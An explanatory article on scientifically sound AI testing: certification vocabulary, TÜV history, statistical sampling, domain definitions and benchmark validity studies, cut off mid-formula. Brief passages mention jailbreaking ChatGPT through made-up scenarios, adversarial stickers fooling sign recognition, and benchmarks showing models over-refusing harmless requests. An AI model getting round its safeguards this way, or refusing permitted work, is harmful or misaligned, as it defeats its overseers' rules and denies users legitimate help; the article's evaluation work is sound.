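# Scientifically Sound Methods for Testing and Evaluating AI Systems

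## What AI testing is and why it needs new methods

AI testing means measuring how an artificial intelligence system behaves, using a procedure fixed in advance, to decide whether the system is good enough for a stated use. Developers test their own products, and government institutes, research groups and commercial testing companies also test them. Demand for outside tests is growing, partly because makers of high-risk systems will have to show that their systems meet legal requirements under the European Union's AI Act.

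Safety testing is much older than AI. Engineers have long had routines, a settled vocabulary and institutions for testing boilers, lifts, cars and toys, and most of these also apply to AI. The measuring methods apply less well, because a modern AI system gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules that a designer wrote.

### The vocabulary of testing

An AI model is a function that a computer has learned from data. An AI system is the model together with the software, sensors, instructions and people around it. In a phone that unlocks by face recognition, the model turns a camera image into a score for how well the face matches the owner's. The system also includes the camera, the threshold score above which the phone unlocks, and the passcode for when recognition fails. A tester has to distinguish the two because if the manufacturer lowers the threshold, strangers may be able to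 unlock the phone even though the model has not changed.

ISO/IEC's international vocabulary, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. ISO's introduction for lay readers, also titled *Conformity assessment*, uses a blood test as an everyday example. An evaluation is a broader judgement based on tests and other evidence, as when a doctor considers blood values alongside the patient's age and symptoms. AI researchers often use "testing" and "evaluation" interchangeably. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used for comparison. It resembles a national exam, which ranks pupils but does not show whether a particular pupil with a good mark could run a shop.

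A standard is a document that sets out requirements or methods experts have agreed on. Paper mills and printer makers follow the same standard for A4, so one company's paper fits another's printer. Conformity assessment means showing that something meets stated requirements, which may come from a standard, a law or a contract. Before selling a doll, for example, a toy maker may check that its eyes do not come off. According to European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, in many cases the manufacturer does the assessment alone, and the law requires an outside assessor only for some products.

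Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a product, process or organisation meets its requirements, such as the certificate for a bicycle helmet. ISO/IEC count an assessment by an outside consultant as the manufacturer's own, rather than independent, if the manufacturer hires and controls the consultant. They also note that a certificate gives no legal guarantee by itself. In accreditation, an authority confirms that a laboratory or certification body is itself competent, impartial and consistent in its work, much as a driving examiner needs an official licence to examine.

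European product law uses two further terms, notified body and market surveillance. A notified body is an organisation that an EU country has designated to assess certain products before they go on sale, according to the European Commission's *Notified bodies*. A pacemaker manufacturer must use one but may choose which. Market surveillance is the checking of products already on sale. Officials may inspect premises unannounced, buy samples without revealing who they are and order a recall, according to EUR-Lex's *Market surveillance and compliance of products*, a summary of the EU rules. For example, an official might buy a suspicious toy online under a private name and send it to a laboratory. The European Commission's *Increased action against dangerous products in the EU in 2025* (2026) reports a record 4,671 alerts in the EU's rapid warning system in 2025, more than half of them about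 cosmetics and toys.

### From boiler inspection to the TÜV

TÜV is short for *Technischer Überwachungsverein*, or technical inspection association. Several competing companies in Germany and Austria use the name. They test, inspect and certify nearly every kind of technical product and installation. Most Germans know them from regular car inspections, but the companies began by inspecting steam boilers.

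On 28 January 1865, a boiler exploded in a Mannheim brewery, killing its attendant and seriously injuring four other men. A crack in the shell had left too little water inside, and the pressure rose until the boiler burst. According to Meile der Innovationen's *Technical Supervisory Association 1866*, an inspector could have found the crack in time, but the Grand Duchy of Baden, unlike Prussia, had no inspections. On 6 January 1866, 22 local entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure their own boilers. Their model was England's Manchester Steam Users Association of 1855.

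Few others joined until 1868, when Baden's trade ministry called on all boiler operators to do so. The association could then afford its first engineer, the 29-year-old Carl Isambert. On his first tour Isambert found design faults, wedged safety valves and staff who did not know how to run the machines. A year later he reported that none of the boilers he had inspected was in acute danger of exploding.

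Other regions copied the scheme. TÜV Nord's *A brief history of the steam engine* credits the Manchester association with an accident level one tenth of that under Prussia's state inspectors, and an engineer in Magdeburg with cutting external boiler damage from 60 to 20 percent in two years. TÜV Nord is an heir of the associations, and the first figure compares two countries with different boilers and operators, so the figures are better evidence that the scheme reduced accidents and damage than of how much it did. Boilers still exploded, and between 1877 and 1890 more than 200 explosions killed nearly 200 people in the German Empire.

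For the first fifteen years the inspectors had no common rules, and each expert decided whether a boiler was sound. Binding principles for testing materials came in 1881, and guidelines for calculating the boiler body in 1884. By 1900, when the associations received legal authority over non-members' boilers too, 273 engineers were inspecting 89,000 boilers. The associations went on to inspect lifts and other electrical installations, then cars. After Baden ordered the inspection of motor vehicles in 1906, the Mannheim association sent twelve boiler engineers to Benz for training. The associations took their present name in the 1930s. TÜV Rheinland dates the change to 1936, when the Nazi regime brought them under central state control.

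TÜV SÜD, the successor of the Mannheim association, now has more than 26,000 employees in about 50 countries. *KI macht Fehler. Wie der TÜV sie daran hindern will* (Jürgens, DIE ZEIT, 2026) describes testers who throw hailstones at solar panels and drive over charging cables for electric cars, and a TÜV AI Lab that is developing quality criteria and test procedures for AI. The companies' trade association, the TÜV-Verband, promotes independent assessment of digital products. A TÜV inspection does not guarantee safety, even for structures that engineers understand well. A Brazilian dam that TÜV SÜD had recently inspected collapsed and killed hundreds of people in the week before DW published *Germany's TÜV inspection system explained*.

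### What a boiler inspector can rely on

Manufacturers built high-pressure boilers before anyone understood them well. According to Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022), designers and operators learned mostly from accidents for decades. Catastrophic explosions are now extremely rare, and inspectors can draw on the lessons from those decades.

A boiler inspector knows how boilers fail. In the nineteenth century, the most common causes included poor maintenance, design flaws, excessive pressure and overheating from lack of water. An inspector who knows these causes knows to check the welds, the water level and the safety valve.

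The inspector also knows the physics. In a thin-walled cylinder, the stress around the shell is the pressure times the radius, divided by the wall thickness, so doubling the pressure doubles the stress. With a pressure of 10 bar (1 megapascal), a radius of half a metre and a wall of 10 millimetres, the stress is 50 megapascals.

Because the relation is so regular, engineers can add safety margins and know how much protection they provide. The European Union's *Directive 2014/68/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), which covers pressure equipment, limits the general stress in a vessel of ordinary ferritic steel under steady load to two thirds of the level at which the steel starts to deform permanently. A second limit, tied to the steel's breaking strength, applies where it is lower. Before use, the vessel must withstand a water-pressure test at no less than 1.43 times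 its maximum allowable pressure, which is 14.3 bar for a 10-bar vessel. The strength a designer may assume for a welded joint depends on how thoroughly the joints have been tested. The designer may assume full strength only if tests of the whole series have shown no significant defects, 85 percent with random testing, and 70 percent with only a visual check.

The pressure test uses one measurement to cover a whole range of lower pressures that nobody tried. A vessel that holds at 14.3 bar will also hold at 6, 8 and 10, provided that corrosion, fatigue or overheating has not weakened it since. Inspectors return at intervals to check for such damage.

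### Why a learned function is different

Even in conventional software, one wrong character can make a program crash on a single input, so passing tests on other inputs does not rule out a failure. But because people wrote the program, a reviewer can read its rules and ask what each is for, and in favourable cases a mathematician can prove that the program meets its specification.

A learned function has no such rules to read. This contrast is the starting point of *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023), a position paper on European AI regulation by two machine-learning researchers and a product manager at TÜV Austria. The paper describes training as an optimisation procedure that adjusts the model's parameters, often millions or billions of numbers, until the function does well on a large body of examples, as measured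 by a technical target that often differs from the quality users care about. Slightly different settings or starting values can produce a very different model, though average performance is usually much the same.

A tester therefore cannot infer from one input how the function will handle similar ones. It may handle three or four inputs properly and fail on another that lies among them, and there is no equivalent of the 14.3-bar test. Vasilios Danos, a consultant at the TÜV Nord subsidiary TÜViT, gave examples from self-driving cars in TÜV Nord's *How do you test AI?* (2022). A few stickers on a stop sign would not bother a human driver, but they can lead the software to mistake the sign for an advertisement or a right-of-way sign. Pedestrian detection had trouble with people in colourful hats, and Danos could not say why.

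Today's general-purpose models, which have no single intended use, show the same unevenness on a larger scale. *AI Safety* (2026), a law blog's extract from the second International AI Safety Report, reports gold-medal results on Mathematical Olympiad problems but failures at some seemingly simple tasks. Even developers often find it difficult to predict how such models acquire abilities and behave, according to the same report (quoted in Computer Weekly, 2026).

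Nessler and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary knife, made the way developers make AI models. The manufacturer intends it for cutting vegetables and trains it on some apples, green broccoli, ripe watermelons and a few other things. The buyer then discovers that it cannot cut a Belle de Boskoop apple, squashes crooked cucumbers and struggles with some unripe melons. It also fails most of the time outside the kitchen.

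The story is absurd because a real knife has an edge. An inspector can check its sharpness, and that single property explains how the knife performs on the apple, the cucumber and the melon. As long as nobody can find an equivalent property in a learned function, the question "does it cut vegetables?" has no useful answer. Nessler and colleagues instead ask how probable it is that the knife fails to cut a vegetable while somebody prepares a meal in a private, non-commercial kitchen in Europe. A tester can estimate this by drawing cases at random from those kitchens and counting the failures. The answer would probably be different for a restaurant, or for private households in China, so the conditions of use have to be precise enough to draw samples from.

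The model here is the drug trial, in which researchers establish that a medicine works by giving it to randomly assigned patients and measuring the results. Danos took the similar view that a test yields a probability of error, which the authorities must then accept or reject.

Nessler and colleagues exempt simple models with few parameters from their argument, because an engineer can usually predict how these behave. They also acknowledge that formal verification works in special cases where somebody can write down exactly what the function should do. Danos mentioned designs whose rules people can at least partly derive, but thought them immature in 2022. For large models, the case for measuring behaviour on random samples is strong. It is more open to dispute whether human oversight, logging and protection against attacks should come second to the statistical test, as Nessler and colleagues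 propose. They point out that a system that passes on random inputs can still fail when someone searches for inputs that break it. One of the three also works for a company that sells assessments.

Updates make AI systems harder to test than boilers, which change little except through wear. A software company can replace a model overnight, and the new version may be better on most inputs but worse on some that the old one handled. After an update, the phone might recognise its owner in the dark but also unlock for the owner's brother. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested. Nessler and colleagues call a model "locked" if it stays fixed after its assessment, and argue that only a new statistical test can show the true effect of a change.

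### What a sound test method needs

Boiler inspectors worked for fifteen years before they had common rules for testing materials. AI testers are at a comparable stage. In January 2026, when NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on a draft guide, its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". Some methods are still better than others, and seven criteria help to identify them.

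- *Stated object*: the tester names the exact version of the model or system, and the use and conditions for which the result holds.
- *Validity*: the test measures the property that its users take it to measure, and the result carries over to real use.
- *Unseen data*: no information about the test cases has reached the model or the people who built it. NIST has started a programme on this principle, the subject of PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, which keeps its test data away from the models beforehand.
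- *Quantified uncertainty*: the result comes with a figure for how far chance and measurement error could have shifted it. Laboratories in other fields already work this way. When a customer wants a pass or fail, the laboratory has to apply a decision rule that takes measurement uncertainty into account, as the accreditation body PJLA sets out in PJLA's *Conformity Assessment Schemes* (2026). For AI, NIST has tried out statistical models for the purpose on 22 large language models.
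- *Reproducibility*: another competent team that follows the same written procedure gets the same result, within the stated uncertainty.
- *Independence*: the people who run the test and judge its result are free from the control of anyone who gains from a pass.
- *Acceptable cost*: the money, time and data that the test takes are in proportion to the harm that a wrong verdict could do.

Hardly any method does well on all seven, because some of them conflict. Publishing the test cases makes a result easier to reproduce, but developers may then train the next model on them. A larger random sample reduces uncertainty but costs more, and when a medical specialist has to establish the right answer for each case, the expense can limit how much testers learn.

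## Specifying what a test has to show

Before testers collect any cases, someone has to specify what the system is for, in which conditions it has to work and how well it must perform. A boiler maker can express much of this as a maximum pressure and a temperature range. An AI system needs a longer specification, because a learned function can work well on some inputs and badly on others. The specification is much easier to write for a system with one use, such as a camera that inspects painted parts, than for a chatbot that people ask about anything.

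### Describing where a system has to work

TÜV Austria and the Johannes Kepler University in Linz have been developing a catalogue for auditing machine-learning systems since 2019, and a software research centre in Hagenberg joined them in 2022. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the catalogue and its central document, the Stochastic Application Domain Definition. "Stochastic" means that the definition covers both which kinds of input can occur and how often each occurs.

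Their example is a detector that looks for scratches in the paint of metal parts. Machines of one type, machine A, make the parts at several places in Austria, and company B wants to know whether it can use the detector on its own machine.

The developer begins the definition by describing the process that produces the inputs and the setting in which the system works. In this example, the description covers machine A, the Austrian sites and the photographs taken during production. The setting also includes the people who use the system. Nessler and colleagues compare a car navigation system with an app that identifies mushrooms. The makers of the navigation system may assume an experienced driver who can judge whether a route is legal and passable. The app's users probably know little about mushrooms and may eat whatever it approves, so an error rate that drivers can tolerate could be fatal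 for them.

The definition also covers the technical conditions that somebody can control when recording an input. For the scratch detector, these include the size and colour of the parts, the resolution of the photographs and the camera settings. For a medical system, Nessler and colleagues would add the specification of the X-ray machine and the instructions for positioning the patient. An informed person can use the setting and the technical conditions to decide whether the detector applies to a given part. If company B also paints parts green, but the definition mentions only red and blue, the detector's test results do not cover the green parts.

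The definition ends with a sampling strategy, a set of instructions that someone with access to the whole domain could follow to draw independent samples from it. These instructions fix the mix of cases a score covers. In the example, 80 percent of the parts are blue and 20 percent are red. A detector that judges every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly could reach 80 percent accuracy on a simple random sample, but would get 50 percent on a sample with equal numbers of both colours. To reach 80 percent on the second sample, a detector would have to be right about at least 60 percent of the red parts.

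Either mix can be sensible, depending on what the buyer wants to know, but the developer has to choose one and record it before the test. Otherwise company B cannot interpret the 80 percent, and a second laboratory cannot repeat the measurement. A disappointed manufacturer could also keep changing the mix until the results improved.

TÜV Austria's auditors have met several kinds of faulty definition. Some developers trained and tested a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland but meant to sell it across Europe. Others did not describe how they had set up the recording equipment. In a related mistake, a team simulated difficult conditions with image filters instead of photographing parts under them, so neither the training data nor the test data contained the real conditions. Schweighofer and colleagues do not count these findings, so their list does not show how common such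 mistakes are.

### Who settles what the text means

A definition in ordinary language leaves some cases undecided. For example, it is unclear whether "all parts produced" includes those from the first minutes after a colour change, when the paint may be thin, or whether a mark that shows only from one angle is a scratch. Two careful testers could decide these cases differently, draw different samples and report different scores.

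For such cases, the Austrian scheme borrows from product liability law, which judges a label, an instruction or an advertising claim by how a hypothetical average consumer would understand it. Schweighofer and colleagues propose an "average informed user" for the same role. Each reasonably informed reader will picture a slightly different domain, and the true domain is the combination of their readings. Test data are then representative if they are drawn independently and at random from this domain. The group would interpret "representative" in the AI Act the same way.

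An auditor can check the definition by giving it to several engineers who know the field but did not build the system, and asking them to sort borderline cases into "inside" and "outside". Where they disagree, the definition needs more detail. Nessler and colleagues similarly require a description clear enough for independent but well-informed readers to understand it the same way.

The comparison with the law is imperfect because a judge is independent of both parties, while the auditor who decides a commercial audit is paid by the manufacturer. The manufacturer also has a reason to interpret the domain narrowly for the test, where hard cases lower the score, and broadly in the sales brochure. Publishing the definition with the score would at least let buyers notice the difference.

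### Can anyone define a real domain?

An obvious objection is that nobody can describe a real environment completely. Suppose that only ten properties of a photograph affect the scratch detector, such as brightness, angle and the shape of the part, and that each has five possible values. There are then 9,765,625 combinations, and a full definition would need a probability for each. Nessler and colleagues concede that no mathematically formal definition exists for the distribution of inputs in any realistic application.

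They reply that a tester does not need one. The tester only has to explain in words how somebody could, at least in theory, gather random samples one at a time so that every part of the domain has a chance of coming up. For the detector, the instruction might be to pick random moments over three months of production at every site and photograph the next part on the belt. Polling companies can similarly draw a random sample of voters without first describing every kind of voter.

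This is a good reply, partly because a camera on a real production line also records conditions that no one writing a definition would think to mention, such as an oil film, a flickering lamp or a fly on the lens. If the detector fails under those conditions, the failures affect its score in proportion to how often the conditions occur on the line.

In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) takes the opposite approach and tries to model the domain itself, using automatic trains as the main example. The method starts from an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur in a domain, with their properties and relations. For instance, track sections fall into classes by length and curvature, and signals by type, state and distance from the track. The method then assigns a probability to each combination of classes. In a simpler example, three in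 seven photographs of cats and dogs in Germany show a dog. If a third of all dogs are black, one test photograph in seven should show a black dog.

Nobody could fill in such probabilities by hand for a railway. Wiesbrock therefore has the modeller enter only the overall frequency of each property and describe dependencies, such as the effect of the season on temperature, as functions. An algorithm calculates the remaining probabilities. The modeller should keep dividing the classes until the system is equally likely to fail on every case within a class. Wiesbrock admits that doing this systematically is hardly possible with realistic resources, but argues that any approximation of the real population is better than none. In earlier experiments by Wiesbrock's group, even rough statistical models did better than combinatorial testing, which covers combinations of properties regardless of how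 common they are.

Such a model helps most where sampling from reality would take too long, as when a railway would have to wait for enough cars to stall on level crossings. But test cases built from a model include only what the modeller thought of, so they omit cases like the fly on the lens. A rough model may be better than none for planning tests, but the failure rate it yields may still be wrong for the real line. Samples from real operation, where testers can get them, are stronger evidence for a figure on a certificate.

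Describing a sampling process works only if two conditions hold. Testers need access to the cases, which they lack for a factory that does not exist yet or for next winter's weather. The cases must also arise independently of the system under test, as a scratch on a part does whether or not a detector is in use. The second condition does not hold for chatbots.

### From a risk analysis to minimum requirements

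A domain definition specifies where the system has to work, and the minimum performance requirements specify how well it has to work there. Nessler and colleagues argue that these requirements have to come from the risk analysis. They write that risk managers in conventional engineering treat the likelihood of a failure as given. With a learned function, developers can still change that likelihood by training a better model or by not selling a poor one. The risk analysis can therefore set a target for the likelihood of failure, and the test checks whether the model meets it.

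In Schweighofer and colleagues' procedure, the developer derives initial thresholds from the business case and legal duties. A risk analysis then leads to stricter or additional thresholds, and the developer turns each threshold into a metric that a tester can compute on independent data.

Suppose the scratch detector checks 1,000 parts a day, 20 of which are scratched. Because scratched parts rust, the customer accepts at most one undetected scratched part in every 5,000 parts. At that rate, 5,000 parts include 100 scratched ones, and the detector may miss only one of them. The first requirement is therefore that the detector finds at least 99 percent of scratched parts.

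A worker re-checks every part the detector rejects and has time for about 50 false alarms a day. Since 980 intact parts pass the camera each day, the second requirement is that the detector rejects no more than about 5 percent of them.

Requiring only accuracy would have been useless here. A detector that let every part through would classify 980 of every 1,000 parts correctly, an accuracy of 98 percent, without finding a single scratch. TÜV Austria's auditors do encounter developers who report accuracy without recall (the share of real scratches that the system finds) or precision (the share of its alarms that are justified).

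If the customer needs the 99 percent for red parts as well as blue ones, and scratches are equally common on both, only four scratched red parts come off the line each day. Collecting 400 of them would take 100 working days. A one-line requirement can add months to a test, which is a reason to involve the testers while the requirements are still a draft.

Requirements for the model also depend on the rest of the system. If a packer checks every part again and catches half of the missed scratches, the detector could miss two in 100 and the customer would still receive no more than one. But Nessler and colleagues describe how people who work with an AI assistant usually mistrust it at first and rely on it too much later. The packer might catch half of the misses in the first week and hardly any after a year, so somebody would have to measure that share again in regular use.

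A calculation cannot determine how much harm is acceptable. In the example, a customer decides this by contract and bears the consequences. When a system reads X-rays or sorts job applications, the patients or applicants bear the consequences but do not negotiate the threshold. The white paper gives developers too much freedom by letting the strictness of the statistical test depend on the residual risk they are willing to bear. An auditor who only checks whether a system meets the thresholds set for it will miss a threshold that was too low from the start.

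Some requirements cannot be expressed as numbers at all. For example, an auditor has to judge by inspection whether an operator can step in quickly enough to stop the system, and the Austrian catalogue treats the requirement that way.

### A model with no single domain

A general-purpose model may write a poem, explain a tax form and repair a computer program. The kind of definition that works for the scratch detector could not cover all these uses. Nessler and colleagues think ordinary statistical testing can still be applied to typical first prompts, the opening messages that people commonly send. A tester could draw a random sample of these prompts and count how many answers are factually correct, or how many pictures of "a doctor" show a woman. They see this restricted scenario as a possible basis for certification.

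A camera image of a metal part is the same whichever detector examines it, but a user's second message to a chatbot depends on the first answer. Users who dislike an answer rephrase the question or add a condition. Two chatbots given the same opening message will therefore soon receive different inputs, and a tester cannot draw the same sample of second messages for both because there is no fixed population to draw from.

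Some users also try to get one particular output. Nessler and colleagues describe this as searching the model's function and compare it to an attack, even when the user means no harm. People got around ChatGPT's rules by putting a forbidden question into a made-up scenario or by asking how someone else would answer it. A determined user may need only a handful of attempts to get an answer that turns up once in 100,000 random conversations.

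Describing the sampling process is therefore enough for first prompts, but not for the rest of an open-ended conversation. A company can avoid this problem by narrowing the use. For example, a hospital might build a tool that uses the same model only to draft discharge letters from patient records. Those records exist independently of the tool, so the hospital can define a domain and draw samples from it. The evidence then applies to the hospital's tool, but not to the underlying model, which remains open-ended.

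### Measuring an ability instead

Testers who want to evaluate the underlying model usually specify an ability instead of a domain. The specific concept or capability that an evaluation is meant to measure is called the measurement construct. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the example of the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. The network is a group of nine countries and the European Union, and its guide builds on NIST's draft on benchmarks.

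Validity, one of the seven criteria for a sound test, has two parts. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, and external validity is the degree to which its result holds in real use. For example, the theory part of a driving test probably has good construct validity as a measure of whether someone knows the traffic rules. It measures this less well for a candidate who knows the rules but struggles with the language of the questions. Good construct validity doesn't guarantee external validity, because a candidate who picks the right answer at a desk may still fail to give way on the road.

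Most evaluators use benchmarks that somebody else has built, so they have to check whether a benchmark fits their purpose. Suppose an insurer wants to know which of three models best summarises letters from customers about damaged homes. Following the guide, its testers would proceed roughly like this:

1. They write down the decision that depends on the result (which model to buy) and the ability in question, including what they leave out, such as letters in other languages. If the ability has parts, such as finding the date of the damage and leaving out gossip about the neighbours, they measure the parts separately.
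2. They list the available benchmarks, note what each is supposed to measure, and read some of the items themselves. A benchmark for "summarisation" may turn out to consist of news articles.
3. They decide how the benchmark relates to the ability. It may measure the ability directly, measure something related, or merely predict the outcome they care about. For the last two, they need evidence of the connection.
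4. They check the difficulty. If all three models score near the top, the benchmark is saturated and cannot separate them. A human result on the same items helps in judging whether a score of 10 percent is good or bad.
5. They look at the number and variety of the items, at the chance that the models have already seen them in training, and at the cost.
6. If a computer program or another model does the scoring, they compare its marks with human judgement on a representative sample.

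The last step guards against a less visible problem, which is that evaluators who have already decided to automate the scoring tend to choose abilities that a machine can score easily. They may then measure only a proxy for what they wanted to know. The insurer could count correct dates automatically, but it would be harder to write a program that judges whether a summary would mislead a claims handler.

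### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence on how benchmark authors deal with these questions. The team started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. The team compared GPT-4o mini's screening decisions with human ones on 50 articles, then used the model to screen the 2,189 against three criteria, which left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read these, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

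Test authors start from a phenomenon such as "reasoning", choose a task to represent it, score the answers with a metric and then make a claim about the phenomenon. A flaw in any of these steps undermines the claim.

| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Used only artificial tasks, constructed for the test | 28.5% |
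| Drew at least some items at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Scored at least partly by exact match with a stored answer | 81.3% |
| Reported uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Gave evidence for the benchmark's construct validity | 53.4% |

The first figure is less encouraging than it looks, because nearly half (47.8 percent) of the definitions were for concepts on which experts do not agree, such as "harmlessness". In 61.2 percent of the benchmarks, the phenomenon combined several abilities, and a single score does not show which of them a system lacks.

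The figure on random items is the most relevant to testing for certification. Without random selection from a defined set of tasks, it is unclear what population a margin of error describes. One author in eight relied entirely on whatever data were easy to get. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, a mathematics exam that pupils sit without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score is poor evidence of how it handles awkward ones.

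The review ends with eight recommendations, each with a checklist. Benchmark authors should define the phenomenon and state what they exclude. They should keep other abilities from affecting the measurement, for example by testing separately whether a model can produce the required answer format. Items should represent the whole range of the task, and anyone who reuses older data should report its weaknesses. Authors should also check whether models have seen the items before, report uncertainty, study models' errors, and state their reasons for believing that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to.

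Bean and colleagues apply the checklist to GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics word problems. Its creators wrote new problems, had people check them and reported how much results varied between runs, which all count in its favour. They also gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would prefer the benchmark to include one, because a model tested without it may score lower even if it reasons equally well. Models did markedly worse on a new set of similar problems, probably because the original ones had leaked into their training data. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but that anyone who uses it as evidence of "logical reasoning" needs to give further justification.

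Some of the review's figures are more reliable than others, because it is easy to check whether an article contains a statistical test, while whether a definition is "contested" is a matter of opinion. Two reviewers independently assessed a random sample of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is moderate. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, including some of the most influential. Most importantly, it counts what authors wrote, and a discussion of validity, or the lack of one, doesn't establish whether a benchmark measures the right thing.

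### What the scores themselves reveal

Another way to find out is to run many models on many benchmarks and see which results correlate. Desai, Truong and colleagues did this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). They adapted two old ideas from the social sciences. Two tests of the same ability should rank people, or models, in a similar order (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity). For example, a new thermometer should agree more closely with other thermometers than with a barometer.

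The team sorted the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal of harmful requests. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models barely differed from mid-ranked ones and four whose results depended too much on the format of the answers. They calculated how closely the model rankings from the other 48 benchmarks agreed.

Among safety benchmarks for bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, the correlation between two benchmarks with the same label was often close to zero or negative. A buyer who picked the least biased model on one benchmark could therefore find it ranked near the bottom on another. The problem with capability benchmarks was too much agreement between tests with different labels. Rankings on reasoning tests agreed about as well with rankings on knowledge tests as they did with one another.

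Model rankings sometimes depend more on a test's form than on its subject. In an analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept. When the benchmarks were distinguished only by whether another language model scored them, a shared concept no longer predicted similar rankings.

BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, may partly measure reasoning ability. One of its items describes Maria and John, who often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be prejudiced, or it may just be bad at reading. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies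 report when they release a commercial model. Those companies may be presenting evidence of good reasoning as evidence of fairness.

In one case, the evidence supported the labels. Researchers built tests of over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, because refusal tests could not detect excessive caution. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to reject more harmless ones, as the designers would have expected.

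This study adds a different kind of evidence for the worry raised in the review by Bean and colleagues, though how strong that evidence is remains open to argument. Reasoning and knowledge may be distinct abilities that grow together because larger and better-trained models improve at both, just as taller people tend to weigh more although height and weight are different things. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of any general ability that raises both scores. They also do not treat weak agreement among safety benchmarks as proof that the benchmarks are badly made, since "bias" may cover several largely unrelated things. That would still be a problem for testers, who would have to specify which kind of bias a "low bias" certificate covers.

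The patterns were similar for models released before and after October 2024, so they are probably not specific to one generation. The data are public, so the developer of a new benchmark can run some of the same models on it and compare the results to see which existing tests it resembles. This is one of the easier checks for a testing organisation to run, and it can catch a wrong label before it appears in a report.

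### NIST's attempt to fit tests to uses

On 7 August 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation"). The framework is meant for organisations that need to evaluate AI in their own setting, from simple statistical models to language models and agents. Each organisation puts together its own series of "events" and "tools", which produce data on "blocks" related to the concepts it wants to measure.

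Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the four stages. An organisation states its objectives and organises the evaluation around them, defines and builds the measurements, applies them, and then interprets and questions the results. Marks, a technology risk consultant, has seen companies become very good at proving that they had completed an assessment without showing that they had assessed the right risk, and so welcomes the absence of a standard list of tests. The draft also warns that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target (Goodhart's law), and recommends combining several methods, including tests in real use.

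A buyer could apply this approach to a supplier's benchmark results by asking, as Marks suggests, what the evaluators wanted to learn, why they chose these measurements, which assumptions affected the results and what they did not test. For the insurer with its letters about damaged homes, a high score on news articles would leave most of these questions unanswered.

The framework's flexibility limits its use for certification. Two companies could apply all four stages to the same model, choose different events and get results that nobody can compare. To build on the framework, a certification body would still have to set a common domain, metric and minimum value for each type of use.

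## Drawing test data and keeping it unseen

Once testers have written down the application domain and the minimum values, they can start collecting cases. For the scratch detector, they photograph painted parts and determine whether each one has a scratch. They have to select the parts at random, and no information about these parts may reach the model or its developers before the test. Developers often break these rules without noticing.

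### Why chance has to select the cases

Suppose an engineer picks 400 parts from the production line that look like a fair mixture. People who choose by eye may take clear examples and leave out smudged or doubtful ones, and the detector would then score too high. Nobody could correct the score afterwards, because nobody would know how much more likely a clear scratch was to be picked than a doubtful one.

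If a random number generator picks when the camera takes a picture, every part has a known chance of selection. The score can still be too high or too low, but only by chance, and a statistician can calculate how large such errors usually are. Averaged over many samples, the score equals the detector's true performance in the whole domain. Schweighofer and colleagues warn that without random selection, testers can severely over- or underestimate a system's performance.

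The cases also have to be independent. Photographing 40 parts in each of ten randomly chosen shifts (cluster sampling) is cheaper than sending someone to the line at 400 random moments. But parts from the same shift share a lamp and a batch of paint, so a detector that fails on one is more likely to fail on the next. With m parts per shift and a correlation of ρ between their results, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If the correlation is 0.05, the factor is 2.95, and the score from the 400 parts is about as precise as one from 136 independent parts. A tester who ignored the correlation would report far too narrow a margin of error.

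Nessler and colleagues also want testers to draw the cases after training has ended, since data that did not exist during training cannot have influenced the model. They consider the AI Act's phrase "sufficiently representative" meaningless for test data drawn any other way. Developers commonly follow a less strict procedure, in which they collect one dataset and test on a portion they set aside. This works only if they separate that portion cleanly from the rest.

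### Weighting red and blue parts

If 80 percent of the parts are blue and 20 percent are red, a system can score well on a simple random sample while failing on every red part. A random sample of 400 would also include only about 80 red parts, so the tester may prefer to draw 200 of each colour.

Statisticians call the colour groups strata, and drawing a set number from each is stratified sampling. It gives the tester enough red parts to judge them separately, and the tester can still calculate the score for ordinary production. Suppose a stratified test gives these results:

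| Colour | Share of production | Parts tested | Correct verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 80% | 200 | 196 | 98% |
| Red | 20% | 200 | 160 | 80% |

The raw score of 356 out of 400, or 89 percent, describes a factory that paints half its parts red. To get the figure for the real factory, the tester weights the accuracy p of each colour by its share W of production:

p = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂

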